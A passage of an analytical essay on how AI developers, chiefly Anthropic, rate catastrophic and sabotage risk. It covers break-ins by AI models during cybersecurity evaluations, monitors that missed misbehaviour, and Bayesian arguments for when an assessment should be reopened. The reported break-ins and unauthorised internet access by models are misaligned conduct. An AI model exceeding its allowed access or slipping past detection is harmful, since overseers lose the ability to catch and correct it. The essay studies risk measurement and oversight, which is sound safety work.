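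Anthropic's policy shows why the timing matters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold to accommodate its models. A developer that revised d after a high count would create the same doubt.

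### Anthropic's change of rating

Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk of sabotage by its models almost the same. In April, the company called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models.

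Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", two weeks after Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins. The company attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, according to The Next Web. An instance of Claude that reviewed the draft, with access to internal messages, wrote that senior people had argued on both sides.

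A conflict check can't be used to judge this step because it requires the probability of the observed incidents under the old rating, and "very low" is not a numerical probability. The rating also refers to catastrophic harm, which had not occurred. The absence of catastrophes is consistent with "very low", "low" and probably "medium". The break-ins were precursors, like the eroded O-rings on the space shuttle, and a checker would want to test the separate claims that connect them to a catastrophe.

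Some of those claims concern detection. Anthropic argues, for example, that catastrophic harm from known misalignment would probably be mitigated, which depends partly on noticing misbehaviour in time. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic discovered only in a retrospective review that about 141,000 evaluation runs had internet access. On this reading, the incidents are evidence of a low d as well as a high λ, so the lack of detected harm should reassure Anthropic less.

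The mixture view best explains raising a rating while standing by the arguments for the old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the arguments are sound and 1 in 100 if they are badly flawed, and that Anthropic initially thought there was a 1% chance they were badly flawed. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then about 1.1 in 10,000. If the incidents were five times as likely under flawed arguments, the probability of a flaw rises to 4.8% and the overall chance of a catastrophe to 4.9 in 10,000. The risk more than quadruples, although the arguments are still 95% likely to be sound and still imply a risk of 1 in 100,000 if they are. Anthropic's two statements can therefore be consistent.

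A heavy-tailed prior would produce a similar gradual shift. An analyst using a set of priors would report a range, perhaps from "very low" to "low", showing the disagreement among Anthropic's staff. A conservative assessor would ask only whether the evidence ruled out the worst case, and would have wanted better support for the old rating even before any incident occurred.

Gelman's approach would involve examining the data model. The AI models had no cyber safeguards and had false information about their surroundings, so the evaluations differed from ordinary use. Anthropic could have argued that the incidents were therefore weak evidence about the rated risk, and it did at first treat them mainly as operational failures. Raising the rating anyway was reasonable because Anthropic did not know whether the prior or the data model was wrong.

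The consequences of a risk label depend more on the action attached to it than on its wording. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. It did not plan to release an internal system called Model 2, but it told Axios that the system was one of many exploratory models never intended for release. If "low" and "very low" lead to the same decisions, a change between them is useful as a disclosure but does not work as a threshold.

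### Why words cannot fail a test

Incident counts can be strong evidence against a numerical forecast, but no number of break-ins short of a catastrophe strictly contradicts "very low". Suppose Anthropic had forecast one break-in per million evaluation runs with internet access. Three or more independent incidents in 141,006 runs would then have had a probability of about 1 in 2,400, even if the company had detected every incident. Critics could have disputed the count of runs or whether the incidents were independent, but the forecast would have been in serious doubt.

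The verbal risk ratings also overlap. In February Anthropic rated three of its four priority risks "very low", two of them with the qualification "but not negligible", and then summarised all four as "low". It set a numerical threshold for severity, counting as a priority anything that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, but gave no numerical probability that its models would do so. Mowshowitz, who would be inclined to rate the August risk "medium", notes that no strict definition separates the levels.

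He also finds an inconsistency in the August rating. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is one part of the overall risk, as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so he says the arguments could not have supported an overall rating of "very low". The objection is persuasive if "low" means the same thing in both places, but the report's wording leaves that unclear. If the report had given probabilities, readers could have added up the parts to check the total.

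A rating can rise even when nobody has found additional harm. Anthropic also revised its February rating for biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters and logging had been off for some contractor traffic, though its later search found no clearly concerning misuse. In the running example, the updated average after no detections is 0.29 per million if d is 1 and 0.80 if d is 0.1, so learning that the monitors were poor nearly triples the estimated rate. Anthropic added that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. A shared w behaves the same way when one estimate fails. Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but nobody can judge whether it raised it by the right amount without numbers.

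Outside review helps only partly, because it can also depend on detection. In its review of Anthropic's February assessment of automated research, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is informative only if such automation would have become public.

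Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August misalignment rating using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers can thus agree with a rating of "low" while rejecting much of the reasoning behind it.

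More specific thresholds allow more useful disagreement. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. The pace of progress is hard to measure, but both organizations know what they are trying to measure.

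Numerical forecasts of catastrophes would be hard to check, since even a poor one might go uncontradicted for years. A developer could instead make numerical forecasts of precursors, such as unauthorised access or attempts to disable a monitor, which could be tested within months. The final judgement could remain a verbal rating.

### What should reopen an assessment

Current rules mostly list reasons for reopening an assessment without saying how much evidence is enough. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to updating their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been materially undermined. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses. These are the right events to cover, but the company still has to decide whether eight detected failures are material.

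Anthropic reassesses its risks on a schedule, and said in February that it expected to publish a report every three to six months. A schedule prevents a company from putting off bad news indefinitely, but a widely used model could reach the running example's 10 million sessions long before the next report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a report but had not done so for the August one.

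Other companies share this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The assessment found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had complied. A company that adopted all the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement without new methods.

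In addition to these rules, the developer in the running example could commit to reopening its assessment after eight confirmed failures in 10 million sessions, after any failure more harmful than it had assumed in its estimate, or after a test with planted failures showed that d had fallen substantially. The last condition matters most when the count is low, because poor monitoring can keep the other two from being met.
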